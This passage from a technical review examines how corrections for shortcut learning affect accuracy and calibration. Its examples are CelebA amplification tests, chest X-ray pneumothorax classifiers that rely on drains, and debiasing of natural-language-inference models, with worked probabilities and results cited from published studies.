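Lu and Ji applied the test to several datasets, including CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender partly predicts whether a person has blond hair. They compared networks given ordinary training, networks trained on data with balanced groups, and networks given various corrections. One correction weakens the weights that matter most for the association between gender and hair colour. The table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA, in per cent.

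| | Before amplification | After amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.7 | 13.9 |
| Weakened weights | 81.1 | 33.3 |
| Trained on balanced groups | 80.6 | 77.9 |

The second and third networks look equally good before amplification. Afterwards, worst-group accuracy falls by 47.8 points in the network with weakened weights and by 2.7 points in the one trained on balanced groups. Amplifying random directions lowered it by only 0.1 points on average, so amplification alone does not cause the large drops.

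Some of the published figures contradict each other, because worst-group accuracy can't be higher than accuracy over all conflicting examples. For the network trained on balanced groups, the error rate that Lu and Ji report implies an accuracy of 74.9% on conflicting examples after amplification, so the worst-group accuracy of 77.9% is too high. The network would then lose at least 5.7 points of worst-group accuracy, still far less than 47.8. The contradiction is worse for one correction on Waterbirds, where the figures imply a worst-group accuracy of 72.1% but an accuracy of only 44.6% on conflicting examples.

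The size of the drop also depends on the settings. Averaged over the corrected networks, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by 32.2 points with β = 2 but by only 4.2 with β = 0.25. When Lu and Ji removed all of the part that distinguishes the classes, instead of half, the drop shrank from 32.2 points to 1.9. Much of the effect therefore depends on overlap between the shortcut and class directions. Amplifying the class direction alone lowered worst-group accuracy by 24.0 points but raised the error rate on conflicting images by only 1.5 points, compared with 17.6 for the shortcut direction. The test does seem to restore the shortcut specifically, but other effects also contribute to the drop in worst-group accuracy.

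A small drop doesn't prove that the shortcut was removed either, because the test checks for only one straight direction per class in the last layer's input and could miss a shortcut in another form.

If a shortcut can be restored after a correction, the accuracy loss measured for that correction is hard to interpret. It reflects only the suppression of the shortcut on ordinary test images. Removing what remains of the shortcut may lower accuracy further, especially if core features overlap with it, and that further loss can be measured only by attempting the removal.

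Lu and Ji tried something close to this. They trained a network to make gender harder to predict from its activations within each hair colour. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81.8%, but amplification reduced it to 46.1%. They then retrained the last layer on both normal and amplified activations. Accuracy under amplification rose to 71.1%, but accuracy on normal activations fell by 31.2 points, to 50.6%. This trade-off could not be seen in the first evaluation.

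Part of that loss may come from fitting the last layer to artificial activations. The same retraining does not always cause a loss. It raised ordinary worst-group accuracy from 38.9% to 52.8% on Waterbirds and from 70.6% to 79.2% on a set of dog photographs taken indoors and outdoors.

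## Chest X-rays with drains: reading changes in calibration

Group accuracy measures only how often a classifier's answers are right. Most classifiers also output a probability, and a correction can change the probabilities in ways that accuracy doesn't reflect. Networks that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays are a good case for studying this.

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain, and a network can label them correctly by finding the tube. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in their test set. They reported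 the AUROC (also called AUC) of the network they examined, which is the chance that it scores a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

The cases without a drain matter most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and a treated one is usually harmless. A drain is real information about a patient, and Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that using attributes correlated with disease can be justified. But a drain doesn't help find the patients who haven't been treated yet.

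Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, evaluated several algorithms on 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. The established algorithms, trained on public data, reached AUROCs of at most 0.778 and were strongly biased towards tubes. The team also tested two of its own networks, trained partly on outlines of the collapsed lung's edge. The next table gives their AUROCs for pneumothorax on one side of the chest. Each row compares the positive X-rays (those with a pneumothorax) with all negative ones.

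| | Intermediate network | Final network |
|---|---|---|
| All positives | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| Positives with a tube | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Positives without a tube | 0.601 | 0.831 |

The final network was trained with outlines for all its positive images, while the intermediate network had them for about half. The gap between positives with and without tubes shrank from 0.166 to 0.061, and the overall AUROC rose even though tubes still predicted the label in the test set. Presumably, learning about lungs from the outlines improved the network's performance more than relying less on tubes reduced it. The final network's training images also came from more hospitals, which may explain some of the improvement.

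Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, give more detail on one established algorithm, CheXNet, using a larger set of X-rays from the same hospital. Its AUROC was between 0.483 and 0.593, depending on the size of the pneumothorax, when the positives had no tube and the negatives had one. It was between 0.801 and 0.875 when the positives had a tube and the negatives did not. On 563 emergency X-rays without tubes, CheXNet's AUROC was 0.719, compared with 0.964 for the combined judgement of three radiology residents. CheXNet therefore had a limited ability to recognise a pneumothorax before anyone tried to correct the model.

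### What honest removal does to the probabilities

Let y be the label (1 for pneumothorax, 0 for none), d the drain group (with or without), and x everything else in the image. Bayes' rule gives the odds of disease as

P(y=1 | x, d) / P(y=0 | x, d) = [P(x | y=1, d) / P(x | y=0, d)] × [P(y=1 | d) / P(y=0 | d)]

Suppose that x and d are independent once the label is known. The first bracket then no longer depends on d. Call its logarithm s(x), the image evidence, and let π be the prevalence, or share of patients with the disease, in drain group d. Taking logarithms gives

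log-odds = s(x) + ln(π / (1 − π))

A model that uses the shortcut adds a different constant for patients with drains than for those without, while a model that ignores drains adds the same constant for both groups, based on the overall prevalence.

Suppose half the patients have a drain, and the prevalence of pneumothorax is 0.8 among them and 0.2 among the rest. The shortcut model's constant is then +1.39 for patients with a drain and −1.39 for those without, while the honest model's is 0 for both. The table shows the resulting probabilities for three images, one with evidence nine to one against a pneumothorax, one with neutral evidence, and one with evidence nine to one in favour.

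| | Evidence against | Neutral | Evidence in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model, drain | 31% | 80% | 97% |
| Shortcut model, no drain | 3% | 20% | 69% |
| Honest model | 10% | 50% | 90% |

On a correlated test set, 80% of the neutral images with a drain show a pneumothorax, compared with 20% of those without a drain. The honest model's prediction of 50% is therefore too low for the first group and too high for the second. It is miscalibrated in both groups although it has lost no diagnostic ability. On a balanced test set, the honest model is calibrated, and the shortcut model's probabilities are too high with a drain and too low without one.

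The shift would be large in the hospital data. Of the 677 one-sided pneumothoraces that Rueckel and colleagues evaluated, 507 had a tube, as did 293 of the 2,302 negatives. Prevalence was therefore 63% with a tube and 8% without. If the rest of an image gave no evidence for or against pneumothorax, a model calibrated to each group would predict that group's prevalence, while a model that ignored tubes would predict 23% whether or not one was present.

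The derivation depends on the independence assumption, which could easily fail. A drain is supposed to re-expand the lung, so treated pneumothoraces might be smaller and harder to see. In this cohort they were hardly smaller, with a gap between lung and chest wall of under 1 cm in 40% of the positives with a tube and 41% of those without. The negatives are less certain, since Rueckel and colleagues warn that some patients with tubes may be wrongly labeled negative because their remaining pneumothorax is too small to show on the X-ray.

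### Comparing scores within a drain group

Adding a constant to every score in a group doesn't change their order. If a correction removes only that constant, the AUROC calculated separately for X-rays with a drain and X-rays without one therefore stays the same. If the correction weakens the image evidence, the AUROC within these groups should fall.

Assume that half the patients in the example are positive and that s(x) is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, centred on +1.125 for positives and −1.125 for negatives. In the damage row below, the correction removes the shortcut but also weakens the evidence, so the standard deviation becomes 1 and the centres become +0.5 and −0.5. In the last row, the correction only subtracts 2.5 from every patient's log-odds. All figures are for the correlated test set. "Conflicting AUROC" compares positives without a drain with negatives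 that have one.

| | Accuracy | Accuracy with refitted threshold | AUROC, all images | AUROC within each drain group | Conflicting AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model | 84.9% | 84.9% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Honest removal | 77.3% | 77.3% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Damage | 69.1% | 69.1% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Common shift | 69.8% | 84.9% | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

Honest removal lowers accuracy by about 7.5 points and the AUROC over all images from 0.92 to 0.86, so the shortcut had raised both measures. Brown and colleagues saw a small effect of this kind when they strengthened the link between age and fluid around the lungs in their data, which raised the mean AUROC from 0.882 to 0.901. Differences in how common drains are can also distort comparisons between patient groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) tested a pneumothorax classifier on CheXpert, another public collection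 of chest X-rays, and found a significant difference in AUROC between men and women. The difference was no longer significant once drains were equally common in both sexes.

Within-group AUROC doesn't show whether a correction worked, since it is 0.86 both before and after honest removal. Checking that requires a comparison across groups, such as the conflicting AUROC. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed combining the two kinds of comparison. In one of their simulations, every score in a subgroup was too high. The AUROC within the subgroup was 1.0, but the AUROC for the subgroup's negatives against everyone else's positives was 0.76. In another, the classifier was worse at separating positives from negatives in the subgroup. The AUROC within the subgroup was 0.93, and both comparisons across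 groups gave 0.99.

They also compared two versions of a classifier for abusive comments. The developers had trained the later version on extra examples so that it would stop treating words for identity groups as a sign of abuse. On test sentences containing the word "homosexual", the within-group AUROC rose from 0.98 to 1.0. The AUROC for separating harmless sentences with that word from abusive sentences without it rose from 0.43 to 0.91. The correction removed most of the shift without reducing the classifier's ability to recognise abuse in sentences with the word, though the test sentences were deliberately easy.

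Unreliable drain labels distort the within-group test, just as unlabelled rulers distort an artifact-free subset. In the normal-curve example, if a fifth of the positives labelled drain-free had an overlooked drain and none of the negatives did, the AUROC within that group would be 0.88 before removal. A flawless removal would lower it to 0.86, which would look like slight damage.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier built on MedCLIP, a network trained on X-rays and medical text. Its AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Another network had generated the drain labels for the negative X-rays, and when the team inspected five images, they found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Such labelling errors make the 0.028 difference in AUROC hard to interpret.

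### When only the threshold is wrong

A shift common to all the scores is a third explanation for lost accuracy, besides damage and the loss of a shortcut. In the last row of the table, the correction has moved many positives below the 50% threshold and accuracy has fallen by 15 points, but the order of the scores is unchanged. Choosing a new threshold restores all the lost accuracy and the full use of the shortcut, which the correction never removed. The networks that assigned every bird to one class after projection may be an extreme case of this, if their scores still separated the classes.

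A common shift can look like a successful correction if one checks only the patients the shortcut used to harm. In the example, the shift reduces the share of negatives with a drain that the model wrongly reports as pneumothorax from 57% to 7%. But it also raises the share of drain-free positives that the model misses from 57% to 97%, and those are the untreated patients. Actually removing the shortcut would bring both error rates to 23%.

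An engineer can test for a shift by choosing the best threshold for each version of the model on one set of images and comparing their accuracies on another. Any remaining drop comes from damage, lost shortcut accuracy or both. Each version should use one threshold for all patients, because separate thresholds for patients with and without drains would reintroduce the shortcut.

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) applies a stricter test to models that detect hazards on construction sites. Any intervention that lowers the hazard scores will reduce false alarms but miss more real hazards, and raising the threshold has the same effect. The study therefore recorded both error rates for the unmodified model across a range of thresholds. It counted an intervention as a real improvement only if it produced fewer false alarms than the unmodified model at the same detection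 rate. For drains, this comparison should use a balanced test set, because if drains correlate with the label, even flawless removal of the shortcut would usually fail the test.

### Why overall calibration error isn't enough

Researchers often summarise calibration in one number, the average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies over all test images. In the drain example, that number is zero for both the shortcut model, whose probabilities are right in each group, and the honest model. Among images to which the honest model gives 50%, a pneumothorax appears in 80% of those with a drain and 20% of those without. The two kinds are equally common, so the overall frequency is 50%. The errors cancel in the same way at every other probability.

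The damaged model can also have zero calibration error. It stays calibrated if its probabilities move close enough to 50% to match its weaker evidence, as they do in the example. Of the three outcomes there, only the common shift produces a large calibration error, and it harms neither the shortcut nor the core features. A damaged model that stayed as confident as before would also have a large error, so even a large error does not show whether the model was damaged.

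Separate calibration for each drain group is more informative. One way to measure it is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the model's log-odds L and a variable D, which is 1 for images with a drain and 0 for the rest:

log-odds of disease = α + βL + γD

For the shortcut model, α and γ are 0 and β is 1, so nothing needs adjusting. After honest removal, γ is 2.77, the difference between the constants +1.39 and −1.39. A smaller γ suggests that part of the shortcut remains. A common shift of −2.5 leaves γ at 0 and raises α to 2.5. If β falls below 1, the model has become overconfident. But damage with suitably reduced confidence gives the same three values as honest removal, and only the AUROC within the drain groups can distinguish the two.

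The calibration curves that Pedersen and colleagues drew for each drain group show that many things besides a drain shortcut can affect calibration. Their classifier was overconfident in both groups, slightly less so with drains. A drain shortcut should produce calibration errors in opposite directions in the two groups on a balanced test set, and no errors on a test set that matches the training data. Their test set was neither balanced nor matched to the training data. The share of images with a pneumothorax rose from 3.1% in training to 10.4% in the test set, which affects calibration in both groups for reasons unrelated to drains.

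### Correcting the probabilities instead of the network

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, argue that shortcut learning is fundamentally a calibration problem. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a model to the prevalence in each group, and if drains predict the label, the two prevalences differ. In their view a correction should calibrate both groups to the same prevalence π*. To convert a probability r from its group's prevalence π, one multiplies its odds by a constant:

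new odds = r / (1 − r) × [π* / (1 − π*)] / [π / (1 − π)]

When π* is 0.5, a probability of 80% in a group with a prevalence of 0.8 and a probability of 20% in a group with a prevalence of 0.2 both become 50%. This is the change from the shortcut model to the honest model in the derivation above.

They propose two methods. The first acts during training: it calculates the average score of positives with a drain and of positives without one, does the same for negatives, and adds a penalty that grows with the difference between drain groups. A variant averages over the whole training set instead of one small batch, which makes the averages more stable. The second method leaves the trained network unchanged and fits a separate calibration curve for each drain group on validation images, weighted so that positives and negatives count equally. Each new score is then passed through the curve for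 its group.

They tested both on CheXpert and SIIM-ACR, two sets of chest X-rays. In the training data, 75% of the positives had a drain and 75% of the negatives did not. CheXpert has no drain labels, so they trained a drain detector on non-expert labels from *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) and kept only the images with its most confident predictions. Each dataset had 100 test images, 25 from each of the four groups.

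The table shows how the calibration curves affect networks with ordinary training. "Aligned AUROC" compares positives that have a drain against negatives that don't. DenseNet is a convolutional network trained in full. MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight are large pretrained networks that were kept frozen while a small classifier was trained on top.

| | Aligned AUROC | Conflicting AUROC |
|---|---|---|
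| CheXpert, DenseNet | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
| CheXpert, MedSigLIP | 0.893 → 0.757 | 0.568 → 0.874 |
| CheXpert, MedImageInsight | 0.898 → 0.730 | 0.642 → 0.893 |
| SIIM-ACR, DenseNet | 0.991 → 0.893 | 0.496 → 0.731 |

Kina and Petersen ranked the methods by the harmonic mean of the two AUROCs, which penalises raising one by lowering the other. For DenseNet on CheXpert, the calibration curves raised this mean from 0.37 to 0.73, the best result for that network. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, which retrains the last layer on a small balanced set, reached 0.56. The comparison favours the curves, though, because they use the drain label of every test image, which the retrained layer does not receive.

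DenseNet's figures agree well with the calibration account. If 75% of positives and 25% of negatives have a drain, a model calibrated to both the drain and no-drain groups should separate their log-odds by ln 9, or about 2.2. If the evidence is normally distributed and the AUROC within each group is 0.77, the aligned AUROC should be 0.99 and the conflicting AUROC 0.22, close to the observed 0.995 and 0.23. Perfect equalisation would bring both to 0.77. The observed 0.73 is consistent with this, because an AUROC based on 25 positives and 25 negatives has a standard error of about 0.07.

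The two frozen networks fit less well, because after recalibration their conflicting AUROC is higher than their aligned one, as if the curves had subtracted too much from the scores of patients with drains. Someone who measured only the aligned AUROC would see MedSigLIP fall from 0.893 to 0.757 and might attribute the whole drop to damage. When MedSigLIP was trained with the penalty, its aligned AUROC was already lower than its conflicting one (0.681 versus 0.857), and recalibration widened the gap (0.577 versus 0.912). Kina and Petersen report that recalibration slightly worsens models trained with their penalty, but they do not establish why.

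### Are the network's diagnostic features intact?

Kina and Petersen conclude from DenseNet's recovery that the diagnostic features remain in its representation (the activations that enter its final classifier) and that the classifier is the main bottleneck. Part of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose the scores contained no information about disease within either drain group. The aligned AUROC would then be the probability that an image with a drain scores higher than one without, and the conflicting AUROC would be the probability of the reverse, so the two would add up to 1. DenseNet's add up to 1.22 before recalibration and 1.46 after it, so its scores must contain such information. CheXNet's scores must too, because even its lowest published values for the two AUROCs, 0.483 and 0.801, add up to 1.28.

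The calibration curves can't have created this information, because a curve that rises throughout doesn't change the order of scores within its group or the AUROC within that group. The scores from DenseNet's final classifier therefore already reflected at least some of the diagnostic evidence, along with a large increase for drains. Once the curves removed that increase, the evidence showed in the comparison across groups.

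How much evidence DenseNet had lost, or never learned, is a separate question that would take a reference model to answer. Kina and Petersen don't report one, or AUROCs within the drain groups. But MedImageInsight, trained with the penalty, reached a harmonic mean of 0.828 on CheXpert, about 0.1 more than the recalibrated DenseNet. The X-rays therefore seem to contain usable evidence that DenseNet's scores lack, although a difference of 0.1 is not far outside the sampling error.

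The experiment also can't show that projection or pruning would be harmless, because recalibration doesn't change the activations. It could still serve as a benchmark for those methods. If the drain direction overlaps with the features of a collapsed lung, projecting it out will lower the AUROC within the drain groups, whereas recalibration can't. An engineer could apply both corrections to the same network and attribute any difference in AUROC within the groups to the projection.

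Since the network still responds to drains after recalibration, the corrected score depends on each new patient's drain label. The shortcut model in the first example gives a patient with a drain and neutral evidence an 80% probability of disease. If the drain label is correct, recalibration lowers this to 50%. If someone has overlooked the drain, recalibration uses the curve for drain-free patients and raises it to 94%. *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) proposes estimating missing shortcut labels during training from the predictions of an ordinarily trained network, on the assumption that these mostly follow the shortcut. DenseNet's predictions on CheXpert might be suitable, but MedImageInsight's follow drains much less closely.

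## Sentence pairs: whether lost accuracy on the original test set is avoidable

Most of the corrections described so far reduce accuracy on a correlated test set. Researchers who work on language disagree about whether this loss is avoidable. Their evidence comes mainly from *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. The right answer is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise.

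The two main datasets, SNLI and MNLI, each contain hundreds of thousands of sentence pairs. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and their wording often hinted at the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that "nobody" and "never" are typical of contradictions, while "because" and adjectives such as "sad" are typical of neutral hypotheses. A simple classifier given only the hypothesis was right on 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, compared with 34% or 35% for always choosing the most common label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in hypotheses written by language models.

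The second shortcut is word overlap, where a model assumes entailment whenever the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs in MNLI for which this rule gives the right answer and 261 for which it doesn't. They then built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs in which every hypothesis uses only words from its premise but only half of the hypotheses follow from it, so complete overlap doesn't help predict the label. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor".

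McCoy and colleagues trained four networks on MNLI, including the language model BERT, which scored about 84% on MNLI. On HANS, all four nearly always answered "entailment", so they were almost always right on pairs with that label but mostly scored below 10% on the others. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample of HANS, so a careful reader can find the right answers.

### An expected loss or a defect

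He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, first train a biased classifier on features that shouldn't be enough for the task, such as the hypothesis alone. They then train the main network while multiplying its probabilities by those of the biased classifier:

combined probability of a label ∝ biased classifier's probability × main network's probability

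Training adjusts the main network until the combined probabilities fit the labels. After training, the main network makes predictions without the biased classifier. Later papers call this method product of experts.

Suppose the biased classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9, while the untrained main network gives each of the three labels a third. The combined probability of the right label is 0.9. The strength of the training signal for that label is one minus this probability, or 0.1, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training. The network therefore learns little from pairs that the shortcut already solves.

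The table shows BERT's results with different biased classifiers. The HANS column gives F1 scores for non-entailment on hypotheses that reuse the premise's words in another order, copy a continuous stretch of the premise, or copy one of its complete grammatical units.

| Input of the biased classifier | SNLI accuracy | MNLI accuracy | HANS, non-entailment F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 90.8 | 84.5 | 7.8 / 0.4 / 11.9 |
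| Hypothesis only | 89.8 | 84.3 | 79.8 / 23.7 / 40.8 |
| Both sentences, without word order | 84.7 | 82.1 | 75.2 / 29.5 / 40.3 |
| Chosen overlap and negation features | 86.5 | 81.7 | 70.9 / 41.2 / 61.0 |

He et al. say the drop on the original test sets is expected because their method doesn't optimise accuracy on the training distribution and reduces the effective amount of training data. Only the first reason describes lost shortcut accuracy. A network trained on effectively less data learns the core features less well, so that part of the drop is collateral damage.

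One of their experiments isolates the second reason. They put a label, such as "contradiction and", in front of each SNLI hypothesis. The label was usually right in training but random in testing, so a correction could not lose accuracy by ignoring it. An ideal correction, built with knowledge of the inserted labels, discarded the pairs whose answers they revealed. It still lost accuracy when those pairs made up most of the training set, because too few pairs were left to learn from.

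He and colleagues also tried removing every training pair that the biased classifier got right. With the hypothesis-only classifier, BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell to 71.2%. They attribute the drop to the smaller training set, but Gururangan and colleagues had warned that deleting the contradictions that contain "no" makes the word a sign of the other two labels. This reversal must have affected two of the smaller networks, which scored 27.1% and 22.2% on SNLI after training on the pairs that the classifier without word order got wrong. A network with too little data would guess and score about 33%, so scores well below that mean it learned a misleading rule.

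Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, treat the loss as a defect. If a correction really improves a model's reasoning, they argue, the model should still get the clear cases right that it got right before, even when those contain a shortcut. Their method, confidence regularisation, keeps all the training pairs. An ordinarily trained teacher network first assigns probabilities to the labels of each pair. If β is the biased classifier's probability for the right label, each teacher probability p becomes

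p^(1−β) / (sum of the same expression over all labels)

The main network then learns to reproduce these softened probabilities. If the teacher gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and β is 0.8, the new targets are about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. The network still learns the teacher's answer, but with less confidence.

When Utama and colleagues used this method to reduce reliance on word overlap, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, and accuracy on MNLI went from 84.6% to 84.7%. Product of experts reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on MNLI.

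Confidence regularisation did reduce accuracy on another task, deciding whether two Quora questions are duplicates. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 85.0% on duplicates and from 92.5% to 91.5% on other pairs. Almost 80% of the Quora training pairs can be classified correctly from overlap features alone. The biased classifier gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the training pairs, compared with 12% in MNLI. How much accuracy a correction loses therefore depends on how much of the dataset can be classified correctly using the shortcut.

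### What kept accuracy implies

As with the coloured digits, a model that ignores the shortcut can't match the best model that uses it if the shortcut would change the best answer on some test examples. But BERT's 84% on MNLI leaves room for improvement, since McCoy and colleagues cite 92% for crowd workers. A network could therefore stop using the shortcut and make up the lost accuracy through better language understanding.

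Accuracy may therefore stay the same because some of the shortcut remains, because the network has become better at using core features, or because the shortcut was redundant on that test set.

Complete word overlap seems nearly redundant on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues' counts total 2,419 of 392,702 training pairs, or 0.6%. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, seem to have counted more loosely, since the size of their dataset implies about 9,300 such pairs, or 2.4%. The overlap rule is right on 89% of the pairs in the first count. If a network that had dropped the rule were right on 84%, it would lose 5 points on at most 2.4% of the test set, or about 0.1 points overall. Most of the 1.6 points that product of experts lost must come from something else. One candidate is partial overlap, which can serve as a weaker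 clue on many more pairs.

Another experiment by McCoy and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They added 30,000 pairs resembling HANS to the MNLI training data. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The MNLI accuracy of a simpler network that ignores word order fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. This network could not represent who paid whom, so it could fit the new pairs only by changing how it treated the same words elsewhere. The 6.4-point loss is far more than complete overlap could account for, so most of it was probably damage.

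There are also signs that corrected networks keep some of the shortcut. Confidence regularisation softens the teacher's probabilities but never changes which label has the highest one, so it still teaches the network every answer that the teacher reached through the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear classifiers to detect complete overlap from a network's activations. The classifiers were right 88.8% of the time for ordinary BERT and 92.3% for a version trained with confidence regularisation. Yet the corrected network was more accurate on non-entailed HANS pairs with reordered words, at 53.2% against 38.9%. Both of these accuracies varied widely between runs. The activations can therefore represent a shortcut more clearly while the answers depend on it less, perhaps because a network has to detect overlap in order to discount it.

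Better use of core features may also explain part of the result. Distillation, which trains a network on a teacher's probabilities, often helps by itself. When Utama and colleagues distilled without softening the probabilities, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.6% on held-out MNLI pairs and from 61.1% to 64.4% on HANS. The full method, which includes softening, scored 84.3% on MNLI and 69.1% on HANS. The distilled network is the fairer baseline, and compared with it, softening lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.3 points, about as much as the scores vary between runs.

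Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, combined distillation with a correction for four shortcuts in question answering. With one large training set, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 63.7% to 65.0% on held-out questions from that source, and from 34.0% to 36.4% on average over six other datasets. Better reading would explain both gains, but they warn that unlearning one shortcut doesn't by itself show that a model has learned anything more general.

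Utama and colleagues also recombined a network trained by product of experts with its biased classifier. Accuracy on both MNLI and HANS returned to its original level, which was poor on HANS. They regard this as counterproductive, but it supports He and colleagues' first reason, because restoring the shortcut was enough to recover the lost points. It doesn't rule out the second, since the biased classifier is right on exactly the pairs that received little weight in training and could compensate if the network had become worse at reading them.

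### Easy, hard and edited pairs

Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into *easy* pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and *hard* pairs, which it got wrong. For the telltale words, easy pairs are aligned examples and hard pairs are conflicting ones. *HypoNLI* (2020), which uses a similar division, gives the example of a hypothesis about a gentleman "with no chest hair", which follows from a premise about a bare-chested man although "no" usually signals a contradiction.

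Utama and colleagues reported accuracy on the full MNLI test set and on its hard pairs. We infer from Gururangan and colleagues' scores that about 55% of the set is easy, which lets us calculate accuracy on the easy pairs too. The last column weights easy pairs by one third and hard pairs by two thirds, because a clue unrelated to the label would be right a third of the time if the three labels were equally common. Learned-mixin is a variant of product of experts in which the network learns how much weight to give the biased classifier.

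| Correction for telltale words | All | Hard | Easy | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 76.8 | 91.0 | 81.5 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.1 | 78.3 | 88.9 | 81.8 |
| Product of experts | 82.8 | 79.8 | 85.3 | 81.6 |
| Learned-mixin | 79.5 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 79.4 |

Confidence regularisation lost almost no accuracy here, but it narrowed the gap between easy and hard pairs only from 14.2 points to 10.6. Product of experts narrowed the gap to 5.5 points. Its overall accuracy fell by 1.8 points while its reweighted accuracy stayed the same, so the overall drop came from lost shortcut accuracy. The model may still have suffered some damage, because losing a misleading clue should have raised its reweighted accuracy. Learned-mixin closed the gap but lost two points of reweighted accuracy, which looks more like damage.

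These differences are small, and each row comes from a single trained network. On a second MNLI test set, with texts from other genres, confidence regularisation improved accuracy by 1.4 points on hard pairs and about half a point on easy ones. Product of experts raised overall accuracy there from 83.3% to 84.1%, although it had lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on development data from the same genres.

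Hard pairs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to telltale words, so a gap doesn't prove that a network uses those words. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tests this by replacing the premises with uninformative ones. The language model RoBERTa then scored 23.3 points higher on easy hypotheses than on hard ones, where it was below chance. Since the premises contained nothing useful, it must have used clues in the hypotheses.

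In minimally edited pairs, the label still depends on the premise. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people revised SNLI premises so that the same hypothesis took a different label. Each hypothesis appears with its original premise and two revised ones, once with each label, so a model that reads only the hypothesis can be right on only one pair in three. A network trained on pairs with revised hypotheses scored 71.9% on original pairs but only 47.4% on pairs with revised premises. Edited premises can also test whether a model relies on word overlap. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge", though both premises contain the same words.

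The next table uses invented numbers to show how such sets could separate the three explanations. Half the test pairs are easy, and every network scores 84% overall. The last column gives the share of hypotheses for which the network answers correctly with all three premises.

| | Easy | Hard | Right with all three premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 91 | 77 | 40 |
| Shortcut still in use | 91 | 77 | 40 |
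| Better use of core features | 86 | 82 | 60 |
| Shortcut redundant on the test set | 91 | 77 | 55 |

The easy and hard subsets show which network reads better, but not whether a shortcut remains or was redundant, because the answers on the original test set are the same in both cases. The edited pairs show the difference because they contain the conflicts that the original set lacks. However, editing can leave traces of its own. In the same study, people also edited film reviews, and a classifier could tell the edited reviews from the originals 77.3% of the time.

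HANS gives a similar comparison for projection. *UNMASK* (2026) used LEACE on a BERT model. LEACE erases a concept from the activations by a linear projection. Accuracy on the three kinds of non-entailed pairs rose from 10% to 50%, from 1% to 36% and from 5% to 34%, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell from about 99% to 72%. Some of that fall was unavoidable because the model had answered "entailment" almost every time. Overall accuracy on HANS, where overlap is uninformative, rose from 52.4% to 57.3%. Product of experts reached 63.8%, which suggests that the projection left more of the shortcut in place or did more damage. Even this difference is uncertain, because each method had only three runs, with spreads of about four points.

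### Two small language models

Newer language models can still partly predict the label from the hypothesis alone. On MNLI, the large models tested in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) kept 26% to 51% of their above-chance AUC without the premise. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, an ACL 2026 student workshop paper, Singh (2026) tried to correct this in two small models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B.

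Singh trained them on data in which 99% of the examples contained a shortcut. In MNLI, reduced to two labels, the shortcut was high word overlap. Singh added one of two artificial shortcuts to SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Either negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case, or a speaker's number in front of the sentence indicated the label.

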